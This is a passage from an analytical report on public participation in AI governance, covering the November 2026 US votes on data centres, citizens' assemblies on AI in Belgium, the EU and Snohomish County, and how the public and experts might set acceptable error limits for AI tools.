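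Himmelreich is also less hostile to assemblies than his title suggests. As Maas and Moreno Inglés point out, he favours a deliberative approach to governing AI and objects to the idea that more participation is always better. His worry about resources applies mainly to plans that involve everybody, and an assembly of 29 people takes very little of a county's time. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common sceptical arguments they consider mistaken, though they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

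### The American votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Data centres lost 40 of the votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. The questions varied a good deal, as these examples from Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, show:

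| Question | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | Granville and Piqua, Ohio | Approved |
| Ban those using more than 25 megawatts | Sunbury and Defiance, Ohio | Approved |
| Require voters' approval for any development above $450 million | A community in Wisconsin | Approved |
| Support data centres (advisory only) | A community in New Jersey | Rejected |
| Require extra review of industrial projects, including data centres | Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected |

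The binding measures gave ordinary people more power than almost any assembly has had. Every voter in Granville could take part, and the result was a ban rather than a recommendation. Organised groups did much of the campaigning. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots movement, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages and won all ten, several with more than 70% of the vote. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Black environmental organisers had been fighting data centres for years before the election.

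A vote like this can settle whether a town will accept a certain kind of building. It can't show whether voters would have preferred a limit of 50 megawatts to one of 25, or settle where the computers should go instead. If Sunbury's ban sends a project to the next town, people there may get the noise and the higher demand for power even though they couldn't vote on the ban.

The results are also weaker evidence of public opinion on AI than the headlines suggest. Mahoney found anger over utility costs and pollution, which a large warehouse or a smelter might also provoke. Somebody who voted for a ban may use a chatbot every day and want no limits on what it can do. The places that voted were not a random sample, since somebody first had to get a measure onto the ballot. A Bowling Green State University poll cited by Trapnell, in which 71% favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, is better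 evidence for Ohio as a whole.

The elections held the same day covered more subjects but showed less clearly what voters wanted. Several winners had made promises about data centres. James Talarico, elected senator in Texas, wants to end a state sales tax exemption for them that may cost about $3.3 billion. Keisha Lance Bottoms, elected governor of Georgia, has called for a pause in building them. Voters can hold both to their word, which Lafont thinks they cannot do with people chosen by lottery. But Ruddock notes that they were also choosing on grocery prices, corruption and immigration enforcement, so nobody can say how many wanted a pause. A Texan who liked Talarico's tax plan but disliked the rest of his platform could not vote for the plan alone.

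Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, belongs to a network that spent millions on races around the country. Ruddock says the network had little to show for the money. That is encouraging, because money could have distorted such an open contest. But data centres were an unusually easy target, since people can see them and blame them for their bills. A technical rule on testing AI models would attract far less attention, and lobbyists might do better there.

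Elected politicians also have legal powers that assemblies normally lack. A congressional committee can subpoena a company's documents, including the error rates or safety tests it would rather keep secret, whereas an assembly can usually only request them. Senator Ed Markey said that technology chiefs would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" after the election.

Narrower elected offices can give voters a clearer choice. Georgia elects the five members of its Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, and the effect of data centres on electricity bills became a major issue in those elections. Democrats won two seats in 2025 and a third in November 2026, taking control for the first time since 1996. A Georgian who cared mainly about her electricity bill could vote on that without also choosing a senator, but no state elects anyone specifically to decide how often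 an emergency-call tool may be wrong.

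## What citizens' assemblies on AI have done and what governments did with the results

Members of citizens' assemblies on AI could only advise the governments that convened them. They had much less power than voters in several Ohio towns, who banned data centres in November 2026. The table compares three of these assemblies, including one on virtual worlds, a related technology. Most of the details about the two European panels come from Petit and Oleart, who observed both.

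| | EU panel on virtual worlds, 2023 | Belgian panel on AI, 2024 | Snohomish County assembly on AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor | European Commission | Belgium's foreign ministry | County council, with money from five foundations |
| Question | What should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds? | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should leaders focus on for the next five years? | How should the county government use AI? |
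| Members | 150 | 60 | 40 selected, 29 at the end |
| Selection | Lottery across the EU | Lottery across all Belgian provinces | 15,000 letters, then a lottery balanced by demographic traits |
| Time | Three weekends, one of them online | Three weekends | Three weekends, about 40 hours |
| Experts | Mostly Commission staff, then academics, then companies | More than 40, mostly from academia, consulting and business | Academics, technology executives and a former prime minister, but no county staff |
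| Decision rule | A vote showing the degree of support for each recommendation | A vote on each text by the whole panel | 80% support |
| Result | 23 recommendations | Nine messages | 35 recommendations |
| Uptake | The Commission cited some of them in a policy paper | Officials promised to pass them on, with no known effect on policy | The council received them, with no reported adoption by December 2026 |

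None of the three governments is known to have changed a law because of its assembly. The reasons differ, and Snohomish County's council may still act.

### Belgium's panel on AI

From January to June 2024, it was Belgium's turn to chair the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU law. For the occasion, its foreign ministry asked 60 Belgians how AI should develop in Europe. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that has run many such panels, organised the panel with two other firms.

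The panel first met eleven weeks after negotiators agreed on the main text of the AI Act on 9 December 2023, too late to influence it. The organisers hoped instead to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029, a statement of priorities that the Union adopted in June 2024. They asked members for broad "visions" rather than specific measures.

*A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, contains the members' nine messages on work, education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes, the EU's position in the world, global agreements and human control of AI. Their more concrete suggestions include a minimum age for certain AI applications, a label on AI-generated works that credits the artists they draw on, and information campaigns in places such as community centres and retirement homes.

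Other ideas are much less specific. Members said that AI should help people at work without replacing them, that employees would need continuous training, and that a tax on robots "may be one way" to pay for the training. If a minister agreed with all of this but did nothing, it would be hard to show that she had ignored the panel.

The members seem to have foreseen the problem. In one of the four requests at the front of their text, they asked decision makers to follow up on the panel's work, since the citizens had done their part. They also wrote that they were surprised by how little interest the Belgian media had taken in them. At the last session, a foreign ministry representative guaranteed that their work would reach politicians.

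Petit and Oleart, who submitted their study about a year later, identify no decision that the messages changed. Belgium's presidency ended ten weeks after the panel's last meeting, so the government that had promised to pass the messages on soon lost its special role in EU negotiations. Some officials may have used the messages without saying so, but if they did, the members have no way to check whether their three weekends made any difference.

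### Snohomish County's assembly

Snohomish County asked a narrower question, which was how its own government should use AI. In July 2025 the county council voted 3–1 to put the question to an assembly, according to *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald. Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, sponsored the proposal. Civic Genius, part of the non-profit National Civic League, organised the assembly, and five foundations paid for it.

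Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that the assembly's organisers put together a group of 40, but only 32 came on the first day and 29 helped to write the final recommendations. This explains most of the difference between the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, which describes 40 residents starting work in early May, and KNKX, which reported 29 members. A later description of the assembly as "more than 1,000 hours of collective work" also fits the smaller number, since 29 people working 40 hours each would total 1,160 hours.

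The loss of eleven members matters because the organisers had balanced the group of 40 by age, gender, race and geography. If those who dropped out were disproportionately young parents or shift workers, for example, the remaining 29 would have been less representative than the full group. The organisers tried to prevent this by providing childcare, paying each member $500 (about $12.50 an hour) and delivering some 250 invitations by hand to social service organisations, to reach people who might have no permanent address.

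Members voted anonymously on their phones, and 35 of more than 50 proposals reached 80% support. The one unanimous proposal was that the county should use AI only if the tool is the best solution, given the scale of the problem and the tool's efficiency, accuracy and accountability. Everybody could agree on that partly because it leaves open who decides which solution is best. If officials decide, those who already want to buy a tool will usually judge it to be the best solution.

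Several of the proposals that received more than 95% support would be harder to get around. If an algorithm's result harmed a resident, a county employee would have to check it by hand and offer a way to appeal. The county would also have to tell residents immediately, in plain language, when they are dealing with an AI system. Another of these proposals would require audits of each system as often as its risk classification demands, which shows that almost no participants objected to regulating by risk.

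The best-known failure was a proposal that the county use AI to help its employees, not to replace a whole department or class of jobs. It won 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 it needed. If the three people who left after the first day had stayed and voted yes, it would have passed with 26 of 32 votes, or 81%. It would also have passed with a threshold of 75%, the lower end of the range DemocracyNext recommends.

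About four in five members supported the proposal, so the result doesn't show that the assembly wanted AI to replace workers. One member, Jessica Rhodes, told KNKX that the county couldn't justify keeping every employee while also paying for a system that did their jobs. The final report to the county lists the proposal as having "broad support", along with several dozen others that won between 50% and 80%, so the council can still adopt it. Belgium's panel put nearly the same idea first among its nine messages.

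### Disputes over scope and staff

Rhodes also complained that facilitators kept cutting off discussion of data centres and the environment. She and a few other members wrote their own environmental recommendations in their spare time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to attach them to the final report as an appendix. KNKX also lists environmental impacts among the themes of the 35 approved recommendations, so facilitators limited the subject but did not exclude it.

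Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, answered that facilitators had to protect everybody's time and concentrate on what the county controls directly. The first reason is sound, because the assembly had 40 hours for the whole subject and an extra day on electricity and water would have left less time for privacy or audits. The second is weaker, because the county controls where companies may build data centres. Within three weeks of the assembly's final vote, the council paused data centre development for at least six months while it worked on permanent rules (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*).

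There is no evidence that the assembly caused the pause. The council acted before members had formally presented their report, and many people across the country already opposed data centres. If anything, members had too little chance to advise on a decision the council was about to make.

The other dispute concerned who could speak to the assembly. Members heard from professors, AI company leaders and Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, but from no county employees. Several members asked why they couldn't question the people whose work they were writing rules for. Nehring had recommended sending staff from the IT department. The county's communications director replied that the county executive, who runs the administration, had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence.

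Independence is a good reason to keep staff from writing the recommendations, but not to keep them from answering members' questions. An IT manager could have told the members what an audit costs or which tools already produce the records they wanted. Without that information, the members probably proposed some things that staff will find impractical, and staff can object later, when no one from the assembly can reply.

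The rule also protected the assembly from only one interested party. One speaker was the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a government procurement company, and another was a city councillor who also works for Dell. Civic Marketplace sponsored Barrett and Greene's article, in which its chief executive praises the members' questions, so that praise warrants some caution. Still, the members asked good questions, such as what happens to residents' data when another company buys the vendor.

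The programme could also have pushed members against AI, since facilitators can influence a group through role-play as well as through their choice of experts. In one scene, an AI operator underestimated the seriousness of a caller's heart attack, though no such system answers 911 calls in the county. Members acted this out just before writing their recommendations. The scene may have helped them imagine a failure, but there was apparently no matching scene in which AI detected a heart attack that a human had missed.

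### What the council has done since July

The council's promise to the assembly was weaker than some accounts suggest. The National Civic League describes a resolution in which the council supported the process and agreed to formally receive the recommendations. The Herald also expected public hearings and a response explaining which proposals the council would carry out and why. *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an AI-assisted article by the German campaign group Mehr Demokratie, states that the council had also agreed beforehand to respond to the recommendations.

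Members presented their report on 8 July 2026. A few days later, the local news article *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council had formally recognized their work. No vote on any of the 35 recommendations has been reported since. Mead and Nehring were due to discuss the assembly at an online event on 2 November. The event announcement, New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, mentions the recommendations but no action on them.

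The council or its staff may have acted without publicity, and five months isn't very long for a county to write legislation. But a reply takes much less time to write than a law, and a council following DemocracyNext's timetable would probably have published its reply and a first progress report by now.

Mead told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation, but that he would be disappointed if it simply filed them away. He also admitted that most elected officials, himself included, had little idea how government was using AI. If members taught the council something about its own systems, that would be a benefit even without a new law, though a modest one for 1,160 hours of people's time.

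FIDE North America, an organisation that specialises in citizens' assemblies, is to conduct an evaluation that may eventually answer some of these questions. The Herald calls it independent, but the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* notes that FIDE would also advise on the assembly's design, so FIDE would partly be assessing its own advice. It could still help by publishing the attendance figures, the full votes and the council's response to each recommendation, which others could check.

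### The EU's panel on virtual worlds and the UK's People's Panel

The European Commission is better placed than Belgium's foreign ministry to act on a panel's advice, because it proposes EU laws. In 2023 it asked a panel of 150 people from across the EU about virtual worlds, also known as the metaverse. The panel is only indirect evidence about AI, but it shows how the Commission treats citizens' advice on a new technology.

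Members learned partly by trying the technology. They visited nine exhibition stands, run mostly by creative agencies, IT consultancies and technology providers, and held their second session in a virtual world that a contractor had built for the panel. An improvised comedy troupe joined a committee of experts in answering members' questions. One member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse in the last working session.

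The panel's 23 recommendations were mild. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies, as secondary to rewards for good behaviour. In July 2023 the Commission published its policy paper on virtual worlds. According to Petit and Oleart, the Commission acknowledged the panel in the paper but kept most of the members' input separate, using recommendations where they supported its own arguments. The Commission also held an online feedback event for members in February 2024.

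This is the clearest uptake of the three cases, but the panel's influence is still hard to judge. The Commission had been running workshops on virtual reality with companies and academics since 2021, so it may already have planned most of what the panel endorsed. Counting adopted proposals can overstate a panel's influence, because some may be measures the government would have taken anyway.

Connected by Data, a campaigning non-profit, convened the UK's People's Panel on AI without government backing. It brought together 11 members of the public around the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted in November 2023. Members could follow the debate and publish their views, but no minister had asked for them. The panel is evidence that ordinary people can form opinions about AI policy quickly, but it provides very little evidence of what governments do with advice they have requested.

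### The charge of "citizenwashing"

Petit and Oleart argue that the two European panels were worse than ineffective. They call the panels "citizenwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Under the definition they use, citizenwashing occurs when an authority creates the illusion of acting for a representative group of people but never seriously considers what those people say. They conclude that the panels built support for EU policies that large technology companies had already influenced.

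They examine each panel's framing (how the organisers presented the subject), process and outcome. Both panels took for granted that a technology would develop and discussed how it should, so a member who thought Europe should do without virtual worlds had no opportunity to argue for that. Organisers of the Belgian panel also stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China, which makes faster development sound like the only responsible choice.

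The EU panel watched a three-minute promotional film by the carmaker Renault about its use of virtual worlds, with no critical view alongside it. Belgium's organisers gave members no initial briefing on AI, but gave them a list of books, films and television series. The list included books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division. The experts included no representatives of trade unions or digital rights groups. When one member asked why a session on defence had discussed Ukraine at length but not Israel's use of AI in warfare, a moderator cut the member off, though the expert later addressed the point briefly.

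The most damaging finding is that Belgium's organisers changed the line-up of experts for the last session because they thought the members had become too critical of AI. They described this as restoring balance. That would be reasonable if the programme had been one-sided, but Petit and Oleart report that none of the experts had directly attacked AI. The organisers were apparently responding to the members' opinions rather than to a gap in the evidence.

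Missions Publiques also had a stake in the outcome. It organised both panels, and it had lobbied for a panel on technology before the Commission chose virtual worlds as a subject. A consultancy that wants more contracts has some reason to avoid results that embarrass its client. Petit and Oleart don't show that Missions Publiques acted on this incentive, and a hostile panel would presumably have attracted more of the press coverage that Belgium's members missed.

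The study finds that the panels' conclusions largely matched EU policy. More than a quarter of the recommendations on virtual worlds concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. In Belgium, members voiced many worries about risk, but in Petit and Oleart's reading their visions prioritised making the EU a leader in a global race. Proposals to attract private investment, keep taxes low and set up public-private partnerships dominated the economic parts.

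If the organisers were trying to produce a statement that big technology companies would like, they only partly succeeded. The Belgian members wrote that a few mostly non-European companies held too much power over AI, and that such monopolies could endanger democracy if the companies' values conflicted with European ones. They also raised the robot tax, wanted AI companies' profits to benefit Europeans, and devoted one message to the environment. In the EU panel, "more than a quarter" means that up to 17 of the 23 recommendations were mainly about something else.

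### What observation can and can't show

Both researchers attended every session of both panels, took detailed notes, interviewed organisers, talked to members and compared their observations with those of other observers. They also catalogued the experts by sector and grouped the recommendations by theme. Direct observation is a good way to find out what happened in the sessions. For example, an official report would probably not mention that a moderator had interrupted somebody, and a survey of members could reveal it only if they had noticed.

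The study's method has practical limits, some of which it acknowledges. In Belgium the researchers could follow only the French-speaking working groups, though similar arguments came up in the Dutch-speaking ones and many sessions included all participants. One researcher sorted the recommendations into themes and the other checked the work, so the second reading was not independent. Both researchers already held the theory that these panels tend to suppress conflict, and someone with a different theory might have seen the same weekend as a polite search for agreement.

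A more serious gap is that Petit and Oleart have no comparison. They accept that a panel may agree with existing policy without anything being wrong. To show that organisers produced the agreement, they would need some idea of what similar members would have concluded under a different programme. Suppose an organiser had split the 60 Belgians at random into two groups of 30 and added trade unions and digital rights campaigners to the second group's speakers. If the second group had demanded much stricter rules, the choice of speakers would be the likely cause. If both groups had written nearly the same messages, the charge of steering would be much weaker.

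Members of the Snohomish County assembly also heard from technology executives, but they still recommended appeals, audits and limits on when the county may use AI. So assemblies chosen by lottery that hear from industry don't always make mild recommendations. The comparison is crude, though. The county assembly differed from the European panels in its question, size, country and voting rule, and AI progressed rapidly in the two years between it and Belgium's panel, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

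The organisers have only partly answered this criticism. Belgium's organisers said they initially avoided a strict definition of AI because they wanted to know what citizens thought and felt about it. They described the panel as a "message to society, not just political players". On that view, judging the panel by its effect on policy is unfair. But the introduction to their report presents the panel's messages as a guide for Belgian and EU policy, and the members clearly expected politicians to use them.

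A better defence is that the members wrote and approved their own text, including its criticism of monopolies and its complaint about the media. Organisers who wanted the assembly only for show could have cut those passages. The members therefore had a real say in the document, though they may have had none in the policy.

"Citizenwashing" covers two different faults. An authority may ignore what an assembly recommends, or the organisers may steer the assembly towards recommendations that the authority already likes. Counting adopted recommendations can hide steering, because an authority would adopt most of what a well-steered assembly recommends. The Belgian evidence suggests some steering and no visible uptake. In Snohomish County, the worry is mostly that the council will ignore the recommendations, though it can still act on them.

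### Design features that go with uptake

The three cases suggest where an assembly's advice gets lost, but they can't establish what makes governments follow it, particularly when governments have followed so little of it. Belgium's panel started late, its messages were vague and its convenor had limited power, so its failure doesn't show which problem hurt it most.

An assembly's advice is more likely to be adopted if its convenor can carry it out. This is Verhulst and Chwalisz's main reason for preferring local assemblies to a global one. Snohomish County's council can order its own staff to disclose their use of AI without anyone else's agreement. Belgium's foreign ministry could only pass messages to politicians, who would then have had to persuade 26 other governments.

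The decision also has to be open when the members report. Belgium's panel missed the negotiations on the AI Act, and the Commission's panel finished shortly before the policy paper it was meant to inform. More encouragingly, Taiwan's government consulted an online assembly in 2024 while it was preparing a law against scam advertisements. A convenor can get the timing right by choosing the decision first and then setting the assembly's dates to suit it.

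Precise wording makes advice easier to adopt and harder to ignore quietly. "A county employee must check harmful results by hand" is nearly a rule already, and a resident can find out whether the county follows it. Youngblood told Barrett and Greene that the council could turn the recommendations into legislation because they didn't call for steps like creating a new department or banning all data centres. She is probably right, but then high uptake may partly reflect how modest the requests were, since the council would find it easier to put a notice on a chatbot than to give up a tool it had already paid for.

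Governments could measure an assembly's influence more accurately by recording their provisional plans before it meets. Suppose a council adopts 20 of an assembly's 35 recommendations, but 15 of those 20 were already in its plan. The assembly then changed five decisions rather than 20. Publishing the plan before members vote might influence them, so an independent auditor could keep it sealed until afterward.

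Political sponsors also help. Mead and Nehring come from different parties and have both defended the assembly in public, which gives its recommendations some protection if control of the council changes. But they are only two members of the council, and its original vote wasn't unanimous. The staff who would have to carry out the rules are just as important, and in Snohomish County they took no part. A council could invite staff to comment on a draft and still leave the final text to the assembly members.

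With little effort, the government could remove much of the present uncertainty by promising the kind of reply that DemocracyNext recommends and naming a date for it. Without a date, people outside a council can't tell whether it intends to act next spring or has shelved the report.

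## Who should decide how much risk from AI is acceptable

A regulator who sets a limit on risk needs to know how often an AI system will fail and how much failure other people should have to accept. Specialists are better than a citizens' assembly at estimating the failure rate, but they can't work out from that estimate what rate is acceptable.

### The parts of a risk judgement

Anyone who calls a risk acceptable has made at least five smaller judgements. For a tool that helps to sort emergency calls, they look like this:

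| Part | Question about the tool | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen | Could it miss a cardiac arrest, or send an ambulance nobody needs? | Evidence, some of it from callers and dispatchers |
| How likely it is | In what share of calls does it make each mistake? | Testing |
| How bad it would be | How much worse is a missed arrest than a wasted journey? | Medical evidence on the consequences, then values |
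| Who bears it | Do the mistakes fall mostly on callers with strong accents? | Testing for the pattern, values for whether it is fair |
| What is gained | How much sooner does help arrive, and what is that worth? | Testing for the time, values for its worth |

Even the first two parts involve choices that aren't technical. Before testers can count errors, someone has to define what an error is. If the tool ranks a stroke second when it should have come first, delaying the ambulance by a minute, testers could record either an error or a success. The company's engineers also choose the threshold at which the tool raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cardiac arrests but sends out more ambulances unnecessarily.

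### What a 15% or a 5% limit implies

A simple model shows what was at stake when members of the Snohomish County assembly disagreed over whether to stop using a system at a 15% or a 5% error rate. Suppose a tool brings an average benefit *b* to each call it handles, makes an error in a share *e* of calls, and does harm *h* with each error. Using it is worthwhile as long as

*b* > *e* × *h*

The county should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens at an error rate of *b*/*h*. A 15% limit therefore implies that *h* is 1/0.15 times *b*, so an error does about 6.7 times as much harm as a case does good. A 5% limit implies that an error does 20 times as much harm.

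American officials have reasoned similarly. In January 2020 the White House budget office drafted guidance asking agencies to look out for "harm that has expected costs greater than expected benefits" (quoted in Budish).

Some of the disagreement over whether the limit should be 5% or 15% could be factual. Suppose two members agree that an error is as bad as a ten-minute delay. One believes the tool saves 90 seconds on an average call, which gives a limit of 15%. The other believes it saves 30 seconds, which gives 5%. They could settle this by timing calls with and without the tool.

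An audit could not settle whether the trade is fair. At the 5% limit, 20 callers each gain 30 seconds and one of them loses ten minutes, so the total time saved is zero. Half a minute makes no difference to most callers, but a ten-minute delay can kill someone in cardiac arrest. A member who judges the limit by lives lost rather than time saved will want a stricter one, and an auditor has no measurement that would prove her wrong.

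A single error rate also mixes up different errors. Let the benefit of an average call be 1, the harm of a false alarm 2 and the harm of a missed emergency 50. These figures are invented, as are the two tools:

| | False alarms | Missed emergencies | Total error rate | Average harm per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 14% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 0.53 |
| Tool B | 1% | 3% | 4% | 1.52 |

Even the 5% limit admits Tool B, which does more harm than good, and excludes Tool A, which is worth using. The assembly would have done better to debate the two kinds of error separately.

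An average error rate can also hide that some people face far more errors than others. A tool that is wrong in 10% of all calls could be wrong in 6% of calls from 90% of residents and 46% of calls from the other 10%. The Snohomish members seem to have noticed this. Al Hleileh, the procurement executive who spoke to them, recalled that they asked whether AI could be "wrong specifically, not just wrong in the aggregate", according to Mehr Demokratie.

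### The experts' reply

An expert can accept all of this and still doubt that an assembly should choose the limit. People tend to overrate dangers that are easy to picture. For example, the Snohomish members role-played a mishandled heart attack, which may have made such failures seem more common than they are. Many people also treat one chance in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand as equally small.

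An auditor can estimate probabilities for assembly members, but the members still have to understand the estimates. Someone who doesn't understand the difference between a 5% error rate and a 0.5% one can't choose sensibly between them, however clear her values are.

The objection is stronger for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Judging whether a model could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen takes specialist knowledge, and testers can't show a hundred members of the public which steps the model got right without spreading the instructions. Frontier AI also has no long record of disasters from which to calculate how often they happen.

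An assembly could still set the tolerance and leave security-cleared inspectors to apply it. Suppose members decided that a disaster would be 10,000 times as bad as a model's release would be good. The expected harm would then outweigh the expected benefit if the chance of disaster exceeded one in 10,000, and the developer shouldn't release the model. But if half of the inspectors put the chance at one in 1,000 and the other half at one in 100,000, they would disagree about whether the model exceeds the limit. How cautious to be when experts disagree is also a question of values. An assembly could answer it in advance, for example by ruling that a developer may not release a model while at least a quarter of the inspectors think it too dangerous.

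AI experts are not neutral about how much risk is acceptable. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them, and specialists who have spent years building a technology may value its benefits more than most people do.

### What people learned at Meta's Community Forums

The best evidence on how much ordinary people learn about AI in a short time comes from the Community Forums that Meta runs with Stanford University. These use deliberative polling, in which a sample of the public answers a survey, reads briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants don't write joint recommendations.

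Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the forum of October 2023, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how AI chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people took both surveys without deliberating. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses and other wearable devices, as the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports. Both groups took a short test before and after. The table gives the share of American participants who answered correctly:

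| Question | 2023: before | 2023: after | 2025: before | 2025: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a "hallucination" by an AI model is | 34.0% | 49.6% | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| What "frontier AI" means | – | – | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| How chatbots work (2023) or AI models learn (2025) | 29.5% | 37.3% | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What data language models use | 19.5% | 24.4% | 12.0% | 13.4% |

Participants learned what the terms mean much faster than they learned how the technology works. After the 2025 forum, nearly seven in eight still couldn't say what data language models use, and the small gain on that question was not statistically significant. Results abroad in 2023 were mixed. After deliberating, German participants improved by 20.5 percentage points on hallucinations, while Brazilians did slightly worse on how chatbots work. Some of the gains may come from people seeing the same questions twice.

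These results support relying on experts for the technical part of a risk judgement, since randomly selected people cannot acquire an AI engineer's expertise in a weekend.

### How their opinions changed

The forums' results are more encouraging on questions of value. In 2025, opposition to AI glasses that automatically select what to record, without the wearer's involvement, rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Participants worried about the privacy of people nearby, but some made an exception for wearers with disabilities who would otherwise have to keep granting permission. Support for having no rules on using AI glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%.

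For the 2023 forum, Chang and colleagues compared each change in participants' opinions with the change in a group that had not deliberated. The difference was statistically significant for 11 proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States, out of about 36 in each country. Chance would produce about two per country, so the American result is weak, unlike the Spanish one. The largest shift in Brazil was a fall of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale in support for chatbots that use people's past conversations without telling them. The same proposal had the largest fall in support in the United States, at 0.6 points.

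A company that sells AI has an interest in what a deliberative forum on AI concludes. In all ten national results from 2023 to 2025, participants came away more positive about AI's effect on their lives, with gains from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. These include results from a 2024 forum that, according to Meta, had 887 participants in five countries. In 2025, a fifth of participants agreed that the discussion software sometimes tried to influence their group. However, an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, and participants turned against covert data use and constant recording, both of which would presumably be useful to Meta.

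The participants did not perfectly represent the public. The polling company YouGov recruited the 2023 groups from people who had signed up to take surveys, and only about 9% of the 16,344 people it first interviewed completed the forum. Neither weighting nor the quotas used by assemblies can correct for participants' unusual willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

None of these published results tests the experts' claim about probabilities, because participants judged how products should behave and who should control them. An organiser could test it fairly easily by telling half of an assembly's small groups that a tool gets 95% of calls right, telling the other half that it gets five in every hundred wrong, and asking each group to set a limit. If the answers differed widely, the limits would depend more on the wording than on the participants' values.

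Any limit would also need regular review, because one that suits the public now may not in two years. Before deliberating, 49.8% of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive effect on their lives, compared with 38.2% in 2025. That fall of 11.6 points is larger than the rise during either forum, although the two forums had different participants.

The 2025 participants also separately rated options for who should decide how people use AI glasses. For public places, 67.9% supported leaving it to individuals, 38.9% supported government control and 23.9% supported control by companies. For workplaces and schools, 80.4% wanted the institution to decide. An assembly was not among the options, and people who distrust companies may not prefer a collective decision. But individuals can't decide for themselves about every use of AI as they can about wearing glasses. For example, an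 emergency caller can't choose which software the dispatcher uses.

### Asking the public who should act

Officials who decide that a risk is too high must also decide who should reduce it. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, put this question to Americans with no professional link to AI. Forty of them read short AI-written stories about harm that AI might do to news and the media within five years. For each story, they named four people or organisations and something each should do. The researchers merged these suggestions into 228 pairs of an actor and an action, such as schools teaching healthy habits in using AI. Another 86 people then rated how much they agreed with a selection of the pairs and how urgent each was.

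The first group named the government most often, in 27% of the pairs. Among the pairs that the second group rated most urgent, the government accounted for only 10%, behind news publishers (36%), technology companies (22%) and schools (18%). Proposals to "ban" or "limit" something tended to rank near the bottom. One of the best-liked ideas, that companies should get users' consent before training personalisation algorithms, came from a single person.

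The study suggests that lay people can widen the range of options. Participants gave responsibilities to schools and unions, whereas the EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them. The study provides less evidence about whether lay people can choose between options. The average rating was 5.65 out of 7, so participants liked nearly everything, and they didn't have to consider what anything would cost. They also never talked to one another, so they did not deliberate. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not representative and that some ideas were impractical or even dangerous, such as having governments punish people who share false information. They want the method to inform policymakers rather than replace them.

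### Which values are at risk

Hillary Moralez, one of the Snohomish members, told KNKX that the strongest feeling she found in the group was that nobody wanted to talk to a robot on the phone. Setting an error limit would not resolve that objection, because people who want a person to pick up would still want one even if the software never made a mistake.

In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) agree with Kaminski that risk-based rules tend to miss concerns nobody can measure. They add that, for contested harms, such rules leave open the question of "risk to what values". When lawmakers don't answer it, the people who build and run the technology do, often without saying so. An engineer who sets the sensitivity of an emergency-call tool decides how many unnecessary ambulance trips to accept to avoid missing a cardiac arrest, and most residents will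 never know that anyone made that choice.

Some critics of risk regulation would rely on fixed rights. A rule against discrimination could forbid a tool that fails nearly half of the callers in one language group, however much time it saves everybody else. Mulligan and Bamberger also want rights to have priority, but they warn that rights can conflict. For example, to find out whether a tool fails callers with certain accents, the county may have to keep recordings and note where callers come from, which would reduce their privacy. They think people should make choices like that through a democratic process.

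They would give existing agencies technical staff and broad authority over AI in their own fields, and involve affected people throughout a system's life. They also want designers to leave settings adjustable where possible, so that later decisions can change the values built into a system. Their approach is closer to stakeholder deliberation than to an assembly chosen by lot. Their examples come from the Biden administration, in which Mulligan held a senior technology post, so she is partly judging her own work. The approach also depends on who is in power, as Trump's revocation of Biden's order on AI showed.

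### A board to sort systems by risk

The Snohomish assembly treated risk-based regulation and deliberation as compatible. It recommended a permanent "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, community members and county employees, which Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* (2026) counts among the assembly's biggest proposals. Mhindra Lukka, the assembly member who wanted the board to classify systems by risk, told KNKX that new issues would arise that the assembly hadn't had time to consider.

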